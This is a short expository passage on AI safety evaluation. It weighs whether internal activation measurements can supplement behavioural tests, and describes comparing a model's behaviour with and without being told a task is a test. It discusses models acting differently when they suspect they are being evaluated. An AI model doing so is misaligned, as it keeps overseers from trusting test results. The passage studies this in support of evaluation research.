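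Internal methods are not yet ready to replace behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for finding the serious failures that those tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Santos-Grueiro recommends recording internal activations during tests but doesn't claim that current tools can guarantee safety. These activations come only from the tested inputs, so someone still has to show that the same mechanism will operate on other inputs.

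Internal measurements can suggest which results may have been affected by the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and testers can then rerun those tests in a more realistic form. They can also give a model the same task with and without an explicit statement that it is a test, as peralice did. A large difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the situation. A small difference is harder to interpret, because a model that already suspected a test would have no reason to change its behaviour when told it was one.
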